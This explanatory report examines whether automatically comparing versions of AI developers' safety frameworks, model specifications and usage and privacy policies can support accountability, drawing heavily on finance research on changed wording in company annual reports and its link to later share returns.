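# Automated change detection in AI developers' policies as an accountability tool

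## What AI developers publish, and what comparing versions could reveal

Companies that build large AI models publish policies on which dangers they test for, how they want a model to answer, what customers may do with it, and what happens to the data that customers type in. They revise these policies, sometimes every few weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main safety policy of the company behind the Claude models, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the rules for customers of the company behind ChatGPT, end with a list of fourteen revisions since February 2021.

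Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its commitments therefore has to know both the current wording and the wording it replaced. Automated change detection tracks this. A program saves each version of a document and lists the differences from the previous one, and a person or another program then works out what the differences mean. The technique is old and inexpensive, but it is much less clear whether it gives regulators, customers, journalists or researchers any real leverage over an AI developer.

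### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and respond to severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more have since made the same commitment.

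Most of these frameworks center on a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. All twelve companies also included some provision for updating their policies.

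*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the frameworks' readers as regulators, investors, civil society groups, and firms that build products on someone else's model and may inherit its risks. It is less clear how firmly a framework binds the developer that wrote it. Anthropic calls its own a "voluntary framework" and addresses legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. Commitments within that policy also vary in strength, since Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Most developers, they found, also attach phrases like "may consider"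 or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, so a law requiring compliance does little to ensure that developers take those actions.

A model behaviour document sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the Spec, anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. Some of the rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user or customer can override. OpenAI names humans, not the model, as the primary audience, and presents the text as a target rather than a claim that its models already behave this way. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the text, OpenAI treats the mismatch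 as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. An edit found by comparing versions may therefore mean that the company changed its target to match what the model already did.

A few passages in the Model Spec concern OpenAI itself. For example, the company promises that in its own products it will never intentionally use system messages (instructions a service's operator gives the model behind the scenes) to compromise the model's objectivity. Pressure to keep such a promise probably comes mostly from readers who would notice if OpenAI dropped the promise.

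Usage policies and terms of service mainly bind the customer. A usage policy is a developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's current policy, in effect since 20 November 2026, forbids, among other things, weapons development, real-money gambling and automating high-stakes decisions without human review. A customer who breaks the rules may lose access. Individual users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service, and those terms contractually require them to follow the usage policy.

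OpenAI can change these terms on its own. It promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user's position. All other changes take effect as soon as it posts them, and users who disagree with a change must stop using the service. People who never agreed to the terms also have a reason to read the usage policy, since it is the developer's public statement of which business it will and won't accept. That statement is imperfect because OpenAI reserves the right to grant particular partners exceptions case by case.

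Privacy policies cover what personal data a company collects, how it uses the data, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is not part of the contract with users, and OpenAI updates it by posting a new version with a new date, unless the law requires some other notice. Of the four kinds, privacy policies have the longest record of enforcement in the United States. In February 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices, for example to train AI, and tells users only through a quiet, retroactive edit to its terms or privacy policy. They cited a 2004 case in which the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, with changing its privacy policy to allow the sharing of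 customers' data without telling them. They also cited a similar allegation the agency made against a genetic testing company in 2023.

### One sentence in two versions

Suppose that a developer's safety framework contains this commitment:

> Before releasing a new model, we will have outside experts test it for dangerous capabilities and will publish their findings.

A year later the developer posts a second version of the framework, in which the sentence has become:

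> Before releasing a major new model, we will test it for dangerous capabilities and may publish the findings.

The two consecutive versions form a version pair. A diff is the list of differences that a program computes between them. Here it has four entries: an added "major", a deleted "have outside experts", a "will" that became "may", and a "their" that became "the". If the developer itself publishes a marked-up copy showing every textual change, that copy is a redline. With deletions struck through and additions in bold, it would look like this:

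> Before releasing a **major** new model, we will ~~have outside experts~~ test it for dangerous capabilities and ~~will~~ **may** publish ~~their~~ **the** findings.

Three of the four edits are material changes, meaning they alter a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. The word "major" narrows the scope. Deleting the experts changes the actor, because the developer now tests its own model. Replacing "will" with "may" makes publication optional. The fourth edit only tidies the grammar. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applied this kind of test to safety frameworks from the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions. It counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

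Some methods reduce a version pair to a similarity score, usually a number between 0 and 1. One common formula doubles the number of words the texts share in the same order and divides by the total number of words in both. The two sentences above, which have 20 and 18 words, share 15, so they score 30/38, or 0.79. If that sentence were the only change in a 10,000-word policy, the whole document would score 0.9996, and a reader who checked only low-scoring documents would miss the change.

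Developers may also describe a revision themselves. A changelog is a developer's list of what it changed, and the revision account is everything the developer published about the revision, whether in a changelog, redline, version history or announcement. Suppose the changelog for the invented framework reads, in full, "Clarified our approach to testing before release." Readers would learn that something about testing had changed, but not that the outside experts had been removed, and they would learn nothing about publication. A silent change is a material change that the revision account does not identify; the term implies nothing about motive. Whether the hint about testing counts as identifying the change is a matter of judgement, so Zhu reports both a strict and a lenient count. On the strict count, the developers' accounts did not identify 64% of material changes.

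Developers' accounts of their policy changes vary widely in how much they reveal. A policy page from Anthropic (2026) lists the successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with redlines for several of them and a short note on most revisions. In the 9 November 2022 entry of its usage policies changelog, OpenAI tells developers that they no longer have to register their applications. The October 2025 entry mentions only an update "to reflect a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". For the latest revision, the company added a four-point summary, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Two of the points begin with the word "Clarified", and the summary links to the previous version, so readers can compare the two versions to see what "clarified" covers.

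### From capture to response

For comparison to work as oversight, people must save the old version before it disappears, then detect that the text has changed, and then judge what the change means. Finally, someone who is able to act must respond.

Saving every version of a public document is harder than one might expect. Zhu took fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, to assemble the history of the twelve frameworks, but still could not retrieve three versions. Developers had also replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

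Software detects policy changes well, provided that somebody has thought to look for them. An auditor who checks a company's conduct only against its current policy will miss any unannounced changes from the earlier one. But a program that compares two versions of a single document reports a deletion even when the developer has moved the passage to another document; Zhu had to read companion documents to tell removals from relocations. After a complete rewrite, a diff marks nearly every line and is not much help.

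Even a complete diff also leaves the reader to judge which edits are material and whether they loosen or tighten the commitment. Vague drafting makes this harder. If a developer replaces "as appropriate" with "where warranted", people outside the company probably couldn't tell which wording is weaker. Stelling and colleagues concluded that many commitments in the frameworks are too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company has kept them, and the same vagueness limits what a comparison of versions can show.

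Who can respond depends on the document. The FTC can take a company to court over its privacy policy, and California can seek fines over a safety framework. A ChatGPT user who objects to new terms can stop using the service. For a model behaviour document, the pressure on the developer comes mostly from publicity, but Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often react to public assessment, particularly where their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators.

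Each step depends on the one before it, so moderate losses at each add up to a large loss overall. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of changes (0.8⁴) would reach someone who acted on them. Better software can improve the first two steps and perhaps part of the third, but it cannot give a regulator powers or a customer an alternative.

### What a change might mean

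A detected change might show any of three things, each of which requires different evidence. The first is a weaker promise. In the invented example, the developer no longer promises to publish its test results, even if it still publishes all of them. The text alone is enough to establish this, provided the wording is clear and the promise has not moved to another document.

A change might instead be an early sign of different conduct, as when a company removes a restriction shortly before it starts doing what the restriction ruled out. The text alone cannot establish that, so someone has to follow what the company does afterwards and ask whether it would have done the same under the old wording. The timing also differs between documents. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so an edit there is close to a forecast. Its latest usage policy,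 by contrast, incorporates national security principles that the company had already adopted.

The change might also be only editorial. On 23 May 2026, the commercial tracking service ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's usage policies that affected only the menu for choosing a language (*OpenAI Usage Policies*, 2026). The service correctly rated it low in severity, but a person or program had to make that assessment. Other revisions can strengthen a commitment or adapt it sensibly to new knowledge about risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a changelog and reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

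Finance is the natural place to look for evidence that changes in wording can predict events. Every year, US public companies file a report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The Commission largely prescribes the headings and keeps the filings in a dated public archive, so collecting them is nearly automatic. Thousands of companies have filed for decades, and their later profits and share prices give researchers an independent record of what happened next. Researchers who compared consecutive reports found that small changes carried information that investors missed. There is far less material on AI developers. Zhu's nearly complete collection yields nineteen pairs of consecutive labelled frameworks from seven companies, and there is no equivalent of a share price to show whether a developer later kept its commitments.

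## Company annual reports: changed wording and later bad news

On 23 February 2010 Baxter International, a medical products company, filed its 2009 annual report (Form 10-K) with the SEC. Baxter's reports had long changed little from year to year, but this one differed from the previous one, including in what it said about the Colleague infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's vein. The share price did not react to the filing, but two months later it fell by more than 20% in two weeks. Around that time the *New York Times* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was tightening its oversight of infusion pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) uses the case to introduce the claim that companies that reword their reports tend to do worse afterwards, and that investors tend to miss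 the rewording when it appears.

Some of Baxter's edits were small. Its 2008 report warned that "additional charges related to COLLEAGUE may be required", which became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" (write-downs of things the company owns) a year later. Mentions of the pump rose from 28 to 79, of the FDA from 28 to 48 and of recalls from 20 to 30. Baxter had stopped shipping new Colleague pumps in the United States in 2005, and its 2008 report said its court settlement with the government outlined the steps it "must take to resume sales of new pumps". The matching passage in the 2009 report omits any mention of resuming sales and adds a sentence about a subpoena that federal prosecutors had sent Baxter over the pump.

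The case is weaker evidence than it looks, however. On 22 April 2010, the day before the first *Times* article, Baxter (2010) cut its forecasts for the year, lowering expected sales growth from 5–7% to 1–3% and expected earnings per share by about 28 cents. MedCity News (2010) quoted the finance chief, Robert Davis, attributing the revision mainly to new health care legislation and a poor market for plasma products. R&D World's *Baxter Shares Plummet On Profit Outlook* (2010) also attributed the fall in the share price to the reduced forecast. The pump can therefore explain only part of the drop. The warning was also not entirely new. Baxter had already written in the risk section of its 2008 report that it could not rule out "substantial additional charges or significant asset impairments" over its pumps, so a reader who compared only the one altered sentence would have overestimated the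 change.

An earlier draft of *Lazy Prices* opens with NetApp, a data storage firm, instead of Baxter. The appendix to the later version adds Herbalife, which sells nutrition products through a network of distributors. In its February 2014 report, Herbalife changed a passage on government "inquiries" to cover investigations into whether its sales network was legal. Less than a month later it disclosed an FTC inquiry, and its shares briefly fell by more than 16%. Cases picked with hindsight cannot show how often changed wording precedes bad news. Measuring that requires a sample that also includes companies that rewrote their reports and then prospered.

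### Four measures of similarity

Cohen and colleagues compared several hundred thousand filings, too many to read, so they scored the similarity of each pair using four formulas. On all four, a score of 1 means identical. They illustrated the formulas with three short sentences. Sentence A is "We expect demand to increase." Sentence B adds a word: "We expect worldwide demand to increase." Sentence C has quite different news: "We expect weakness in sales."

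Cosine similarity works from word counts. A program lists every distinct word that occurs in either text and counts how often each one occurs in each text. It then treats the two rows of counts as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

> cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

Here a₁ is how many times the first word on the list occurs in one text, and b₁ is how many times it occurs in the other. The list for A and B has six words. B contains all of them and A contains all but "worldwide", so the score is 5 / (√5 × √6), or 0.91. A and C share only "we" and "expect", so their score is 2 / (√5 × √5), or 0.40.

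Jaccard similarity ignores how often a word occurs and asks only whether it occurs at all:

> Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

A and B share five of six distinct words, so their Jaccard score is 0.83. A and C share two of eight, so theirs is 0.25. The choice of formula would matter for Baxter, because raising the mentions of a pump from 28 to 79 changes the cosine score but not the Jaccard score, which depends only on which words appear.

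Minimum edit distance is the smallest number of operations needed to turn one text into another, and fewer operations mean higher similarity. Turning A into B takes one operation, adding "worldwide". Turning A into C takes six, because three words must be deleted and three others added. Unlike the cosine and Jaccard formulas, minimum edit distance depends on word order.

The simple measure starts from an ordinary diff, of the kind that Microsoft Word produces when it compares two documents:

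> c = words added, deleted or changed / (length of old text + length of new text)
>
> simple similarity = (c_max − c) / c_max

The second line rescales the result so that the most altered document scores 0 and an unaltered one scores 1. The term c_max is the largest value of c in the sample. For A and B, c is 1/11, or 0.09, and for A and C it is 6/10, or 0.60. If no pair in the sample had changed more than A and C, that pair would score 0 and A and B would score 0.85.

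The same filing can get very different scores depending on the measure. The average filing scored 0.87 on the cosine measure, 0.39 on Jaccard, 0.38 on minimum edit distance and 0.15 on the simple measure. Cosine and simple scores were only weakly correlated (0.21). A score is useful mainly for ranking companies by how much they changed their reports.

None of the four formulas measures meaning. If a company replaced sentence A with "We expect demand to decrease," the cosine score would be 0.80, twice the score for sentence C, even though the forecast had reversed. This limitation is a bigger problem for AI policies because researchers have no comparable record of later outcomes.

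### From scores to portfolios

The sample covers about 87,000 annual reports (10-Ks) and 258,000 quarterly reports (10-Qs) that US public companies filed between 1995 and 2014. The researchers removed exhibits, images and mostly numerical tables. The average 10-K had about 44,500 words. Over the two decades, its length grew roughly sixfold and the number of year-to-year edits grew more than twelvefold.

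The researchers compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, such as the first quarter of 2005 with the first quarter of 2004. Comparing consecutive quarters would have picked up seasonal differences, since a toy maker has different things to discuss after Christmas than in the summer. Each month, they sorted companies into five groups by similarity score, calling the lowest-scoring group "changers" and the highest-scoring group "non-changers".

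To test whether the scores predicted anything, the researchers calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the shares of non-changers and shorting those of changers. Shorting means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. Each stock entered its group in the month after the company filed its report and stayed there for three months. The delay meant that the imaginary investor used only public information.

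The paper measures returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 50 basis points a month on a $10,000 investment is $50 a month. It also distinguishes ordinary returns from abnormal returns, or alpha, which are what remains after subtracting the return a stock would be expected to earn. If the whole market rises by 1% in a month and a typical stock rises by 0.6%, that stock has made money but has an abnormal return of minus 40 basis points. Small companies, and companies whose shares are cheap relative to their accounting value, have tended to earn different returns from the rest, so one set of calculations adjusts for these characteristics as well as for the market. Another set also adjusts for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning) and for how easily investors can trade the stock.

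An average over companies depends on how they are weighted. An equal-weighted portfolio counts every company the same regardless of size, while a value-weighted one counts each company in proportion to its stock market value, so its result better reflects where investors' money is.

### Returns after the filing

On all four measures, companies that had left their reports largely unchanged did better than companies that had changed them. The table shows the monthly gap in basis points between the two groups in Cohen and colleagues' value-weighted portfolios.

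| Similarity measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for market, size and value | Also adjusted for momentum and liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 34 | 35 | 34 |
| Jaccard | 56 | 54 | 46 |
| Minimum edit distance | 39 | 46 | 37 |
| Simple | 50 | 58 | 51 |

NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018), a summary by the institute that first issued the paper, converts this range to 4% to 7% a year. Every figure in the table has a t-statistic above 2.3. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error. If there were no real effect, a value beyond 2 in either direction would occur by chance only about one time in twenty.

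Changed wording had no detectable effect on the share price from ten days before the filing to ten days after it, just as with Baxter. The gap between changers and non-changers opened slowly over the following six months and kept widening for up to eighteen. It did not close again, as it should have if investors had merely panicked. Most of the lasting effect came from the changers, whose losses kept mounting after the non-changers' advantage had soon faded.

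Many apparent patterns in finance vanish once someone looks at which stocks produce them, but several checks ruled out common explanations for this one. The changers had an average market value of $3.5 billion, against $2.5 billion for the non-changers, and their shares cost about the same to borrow, so the gap did not come from obscure companies that nobody could have shorted. The gap remained when companies were sorted within each industry. It also remained after excluding companies that had been through a merger, a strategic alliance or a similar event that would force them to rewrite their reports anyway, although the lowest of the resulting figures, 28 basis points, was no longer statistically significant. The scores were still predictive after controlling for the length of the report and shifts in its tone.

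The effect is still faint in any single company. Similarity alone accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in monthly returns between individual stocks. The effect is clear only when averaged over thousands of companies and twenty years. Zhu's nineteen pairs of safety frameworks are too few to detect an effect of that size.

### Which changes mattered

Annual reports have standard sections, so the paper also tests each section separately. Companies rewrote Management's Discussion and Analysis most heavily. In this section, managers explain the year's results and have the most freedom over what to write. Changes there predicted returns only modestly, with a fully adjusted gap of 12 to 20 basis points a month in equal-weighted portfolios. The risk factors section, where a company describes what could go wrong, changed less from year to year, but the gap was 188 basis points a month, or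 more than 22% a year, which is the paper's best-known result. The amount of editing in a section was evidently a poor guide to how well its changes predicted returns.

The figure of 188 basis points comes from one similarity measure, Jaccard, and from an equal-weighted portfolio, which gives small companies as much weight as large ones. Weighting companies by market value lowers it to 156. For 2003 to 2014 alone, the equal-weighted gap ranges from 56 to 111 basis points depending on the measure, and the lowest figure is not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues describe their results by section as "suggestive but not definitive evidence". It seems safe to conclude that changes to the risk section were unusually informative, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

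The similarity formulas measure only how much the wording changed, and a company might rewrite its report because it has won a big contract. To judge the tone of the changes, the researchers used lists of positive and negative words and classed 86% as negative. The other 14% predicted rising share prices. The researchers also split the filings by tone. On the Jaccard measure, the gap in returns between non-changers and changers was 54 basis points a month where the altered text was more negative than usual, and a statistically insignificant 11 where it was less negative.

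They attribute the imbalance partly to the law and partly to the habit of copying last year's text. Shareholder class actions over disclosure mostly allege that a company left out bad news, so lawyers have more reason to insist on including bad news than good news. In the published paper's abstract, they call repetition the "default" choice, which implies that someone had to decide to depart from it. AI developers do not face the same threat of investor lawsuits over their policies, so the imbalance may not carry over to them.

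Other research on risk sections is more mixed. Filzen (2011), a University of Oregon doctoral thesis, found that companies' updates to their risk factors gave timely notice of bad news, but that the same companies were also more likely to perform unexpectedly well later. An updated risk section may therefore be a sign that a company's future has become less certain in both directions.

Share prices reflect opinions as well as events, so business results provide a useful second check. Companies that changed their reports more had lower operating income, net income and sales relative to their assets two quarters later. The pattern was strong on three of the four similarity measures and weak on the cosine measure. On three of the four, these companies were also more likely to report earnings below expectations.

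The paper's abstract also mentions bankruptcies, but the evidence on them is thin. Lower similarity predicted bankruptcy in the following year on only two of the four measures, Jaccard and minimum edit distance, and the estimated effects round to zero at two decimal places. Bankruptcy is rare, which makes it hard to predict. The earnings results are much better evidence that the altered wording reflected real trouble in the business.

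### Readers who fetched both years' reports

Cohen and colleagues think that the share price doesn't move on the filing day because hardly anyone compares the new text with the old. Nearly every financial table includes earlier years' figures, so a reader sees at once that sales have fallen. To find changes in the text, a reader has to get last year's report and compare the two. Few people may even open the new one. The paper cites Loughran and McDonald, who found that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times immediately after its filing, though some readers would have got it from commercial services instead.

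To test whether inattention was the cause, the researchers needed to estimate how many readers compared each company's new report with the previous year's. Through a freedom of information request, they obtained the SEC's download log, which records the filing, the time and a partly masked internet address for each download. They removed mass downloads by robots, then calculated the fraction of addresses downloading a company's new report that had also downloaded the previous one. If 200 addresses downloaded the new report and 40 of them also downloaded the old one, the fraction would be 0.2. If inattention was the cause, a higher fraction should mean a quicker reaction, leaving less for the changed wording to predict afterwards.

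The data fit both expectations, but the evidence was not overwhelming. On the simple measure, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of readers who fetched both reports (roughly the difference between an average company and one with noticeably more such readers) reduced the predictive power of similarity by 22%. The estimates were in the same direction on all four measures, but only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

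Among companies that changed their wording, share prices fell by 0.19% relative to comparable stocks within three days of the filing if investors had fetched both the new report and the previous one. If investors had not fetched both, prices fell by 0.02% in those three days, which is indistinguishable from no change, but by 0.27% over thirty days.

Investors who downloaded two reports may not have compared them, and investors did not choose at random which companies to study closely. A company already in difficulty might attract both more careful readers and faster reactions. Excluding downloads by robots also left out many quantitative investment firms, which download filings in bulk and were probably best equipped to compare texts by machine. The authors call the result "suggestive evidence", which seems about right.

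They found two other results that support the inattention account. The gap between non-changers and changers was 56 basis points a month for filings made on days when more than 100 companies announced their earnings, and 34 on quieter days. The second result is more directly relevant to changelogs. In about a third of filings, the company made explicit comparisons in the text, placing a term like "net income" close to a phrase like "prior year". The gap was only 9 basis points among these companies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 53 among the rest.

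This suggests that readers notice a change when the company points it out. A changelog for an AI policy also points out changes. The parallel is loose, because the comparisons in the filings mostly concerned financial results and companies that volunteer them may differ in other ways. Still, it gives some reason to think that a developer's own account of a revision affects how much outsiders notice.

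### Had annual reports become less useful?

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, had earlier drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of reaction. They brought the cosine measure into accounting research and used it to compare each company's MD&A section with the previous year's, using data from 1997 to 2006. The SEC had worried that companies were filling this section with uninformative text. Brown and Tucker found that companies did revise it more after larger changes in their business, as the SEC intended. But over the period the sections became longer and more like those of the year before, and share prices responded less and less to the revisions. They wrote that this suggested "a decline in MD&A usefulness".

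This reasoning follows a standard method in finance. If a document tells investors something they did not know, the price should move when the document appears, so shrinking price movements mean that investors are learning less from such documents. The method works only if investors read the document promptly. If they don't, the price stays flat on the filing day whether or not the report contains news.

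Like Brown and Tucker, Cohen and colleagues found no market reaction at filing, either to changes in the whole report or to changes in the MD&A section alone. But they argue that Brown and Tucker measured the reaction over too short a period. Changes in wording predicted returns and earnings over the following months, which they would not have done if the reports had become uninformative.

This reply is convincing for annual reports as a whole, but less so for the MD&A, the section that Brown and Tucker studied. Changes to the MD&A predicted much smaller differences in returns than changes to the risk factors did, and in the value-weighted portfolios only the Jaccard figure was significant at the 5% level after full adjustment. The MD&A had quite possibly become less informative while the rest of the report had not.

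The two papers also seem to disagree about whether companies were editing more or less. Brown and Tucker found that sections increasingly resembled the previous year's, whereas Cohen and colleagues counted twelve times as many edits at the end of their period as at the start. Reports also grew to six times as many words, so the number of edits per word only about doubled. The remaining difference could come from the sections, years and measures each paper used.

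The two studies differ more deeply on how to judge whether a disclosure is useful. Brown and Tucker looked at whether investors responded to it, and Cohen and colleagues at whether a careful reader could have learned something from it. A report can inform a careful reader even when investors don't respond, and in that case more careful reading would help more than better reports. Cohen and colleagues' data end in 2014, before investors or companies had much chance to learn of the finding and act on it.

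## Company annual reports: what happened once machines were reading

Patterns that predict share prices usually weaken after researchers publish them. Luck is part of the reason, because researchers try many signals and mostly publish the ones that worked best. Investors also trade on the published research, which moves prices sooner and leaves less profit for anyone who comes later.

Ivković and Zekhnini (2026), in *Publication Effect*, followed 34 such signals, each based on figures in company accounts, between 1994 and 2022. The average monthly return from trading on them fell from 53.2 basis points before the signals were published to 18.8 afterwards in equal-weighted portfolios, and from 38.2 to 13.8 in value-weighted ones. Prices also reacted faster. Before publication, stocks with good signals outperformed stocks with bad ones by about 19 basis points in the three days around the release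 of the figures, and the gap kept widening for months. After publication, the gap was about 67 basis points in those three days and barely widened afterwards. The signals still predicted the next quarter's earnings surprises about as well as before, so the figures had not become less informative, and investors had on average learned to read them faster.

Investors gain little from a signal that prices absorb within three days, but the information is just as useful for holding a company to account after others have noticed it. A decline in trading profits would therefore not count against comparing versions of AI policies. A bigger worry is that the text itself might become less informative, since companies can reword a report much more easily than they can alter audited accounts. The 34 signals can't show whether this happened, because none of them used text.

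### Later years and other countries

The best test of *Lazy Prices* would apply its method only to the years after 2014. Two academic replications include some later years but pool them with earlier ones in their main results. *Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers US companies from 1996 to 2017. The working paper *When Firms Open Up* (2022) covers 1995 to 2021, with about 185,000 annual reports from the United States and more than 300,000 from about 30 other countries. The table shows how far companies with the least-changed reports outperformed those with the most-changed reports, after adjusting for standard risk factors.

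| Study | Companies | What the similarity score compares | Monthly gap in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | US, with traded options | Word counts | 46 to 58 |
| Cheng and colleagues | US, similar but without options | Word counts | Not significant |
| *When Firms Open Up* | US | Word counts | 23 |
| *When Firms Open Up* | US | Meaning of sentences | 41 |
| *When Firms Open Up* | Outside the US | Word counts | 29 |
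| *When Firms Open Up* | Outside the US | Meaning of sentences | 71 |

The US figure of 23 basis points is lower than the roughly 35 that Cohen and colleagues found with the same measure. The effect might have weakened over time, but the newer calculation also leaves out quarterly reports, holds each stock for longer and adjusts for more risk factors. *When Firms Open Up* gets 40 basis points when it adds quarterly reports and uses the original years, so the original result seems to replicate.

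Cheng and colleagues found that the effect was much less widespread than the original paper suggests. Among companies with traded options, the gap was about 60 basis points a month in the smaller half and statistically insignificant in the larger half. It was also insignificant among members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

Cheng and colleagues also found that some investors had been reading the changes all along. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. After companies filed heavily altered reports, puts that pay out only after a sizeable fall became more expensive relative to ordinary call options, which pay out when the price rises. The difference lasted about seven weeks and appeared only where the altered text was unusually negative. They think informed traders bought options instead of trading the shares,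 so the share price lagged. Where no options existed, those traders had to trade the shares, and the price adjusted promptly. This explanation is plausible, but noisy data can also produce an insignificant result.

The only figures for recent years alone come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nguyen and Shim, 2026), published by the investment firm Research Affiliates. It ranked the 1,000 largest US stocks from 1995 to 2025 by the Jaccard similarity of their reports. The third of stocks whose reports changed least outperformed the third whose reports changed most by about 2.9 percentage points a year over the whole period, and by about 4.1 points from 2015 to 2025. On these figures, the effect grew after the original study ended.

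This is weak evidence because it is an investor's own backtest, a calculation of what a trading rule would have earned in the past. The firm has a commercial interest in the result, and firms have little reason to publish backtests that fail. The firm could also choose its similarity measure knowing which had worked before, since Jaccard had produced the highest unadjusted return in *Lazy Prices*. Nguyen and Shim caution that the past decade may have favoured large, established companies, whose reports tend to change little. Their result also fits poorly with that of Cheng and colleagues, who found no effect among larger companies. The effect probably persisted after 2014, but its size since publication is uncertain.

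### Comparing meaning instead of words

The main weakness of the original similarity scores is that they ignore meaning, and later researchers have tried to fix this. *When Firms Open Up* uses a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. For every sentence in the new report, a program finds the closest sentence in the old one. The report's score is the average closeness of these pairs.

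The draft illustrates this with a mining company's statement that lockdowns had put additional pressure on its operations. Inserting "did not" reverses the meaning, but the word-count score is still 0.93. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning scores only 0.50. The language model ranks the two correctly, scoring the reversal 0.70 and the paraphrase 0.83, although 0.70 is still rather high for a sentence with the opposite meaning.

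The improvement in predicted returns was larger outside the United States (42 basis points a month) than inside it (18). Companies elsewhere have no standard report format, so they more often rearrange and rephrase text without adding new information. On reports in languages other than English, the word-count method lost money. In Japan, *From words to returns* measured the tone of individual annual reports rather than changes between them, and found that tone scores from large language models predicted returns while traditional tone measures did not.

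The method in *When Firms Open Up* looks for a match in the old report for each sentence in the new one, so it ignores sentences that have been deleted. A report that loses a passage and is otherwise identical scores a perfect 1. The draft presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that a deletion tells investors nothing new. For anyone comparing AI policies, it is a serious drawback, because a deletion may be the most important change in a safety framework. Running the comparison in both directions would solve the problem.

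Cohen and Nguyen, who both worked on *Lazy Prices*, later studied the performance measures that managers stop mentioning. *Moving Targets* (Cohen and Nguyen, 2024) covers earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers discuss results with investors, from 2006 to 2020. For example, a chain whose existing shops have sold more every quarter for four years will mention this often, but when the growth stops, its managers tend to talk about something else. The paper scores companies by the fraction of measures mentioned a year earlier that are now missing. According to a presentation by Cohen (2024), companies that changed their targets underperformed by 78 basis points a month on average in the following quarter.

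*From Text to Alpha* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with a language model on calls by 100 of the largest US companies from 2010 to 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the measures in each call, and embeddings matched those that managers had merely renamed, such as "sales growth" and "revenue increase". The companies that dropped the most measures underperformed those that dropped the fewest by 52 basis points a month, after adjusting for five risk factors. The older method, which recognises names and matches exact wording, found a statistically insignificant gap of 14 basis points, and its most common "missing targets" included fragments like "the %".

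The language model's advantage is less certain than those two figures suggest. When Choi and colleagues ran regressions that accounted for company size, valuation and past returns, neither method significantly predicted the next month's return. They also chose the cut-offs for a match partly by checking which ones predicted returns well in the same data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Many of the authors work for financial firms.

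Comparing filings by machine is now routine enough to be a standard test for language models. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, includes questions about which risks a company added, removed or redescribed between two years. Wider use of such models should make prices reflect new information sooner. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, since updated) found that the returns from trading on language models' analysis of news headlines fell as more investors adopted the technology. But *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026), which used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025, found that public text still held information about later returns that standard valuation measures did not capture. Neither study compares successive versions of a document, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether the *Lazy Prices* effect will last.

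### Companies that write for machines

Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports from the SEC rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Companies had good reason to think software was reading their reports, although a download does not prove that a program analysed the file.

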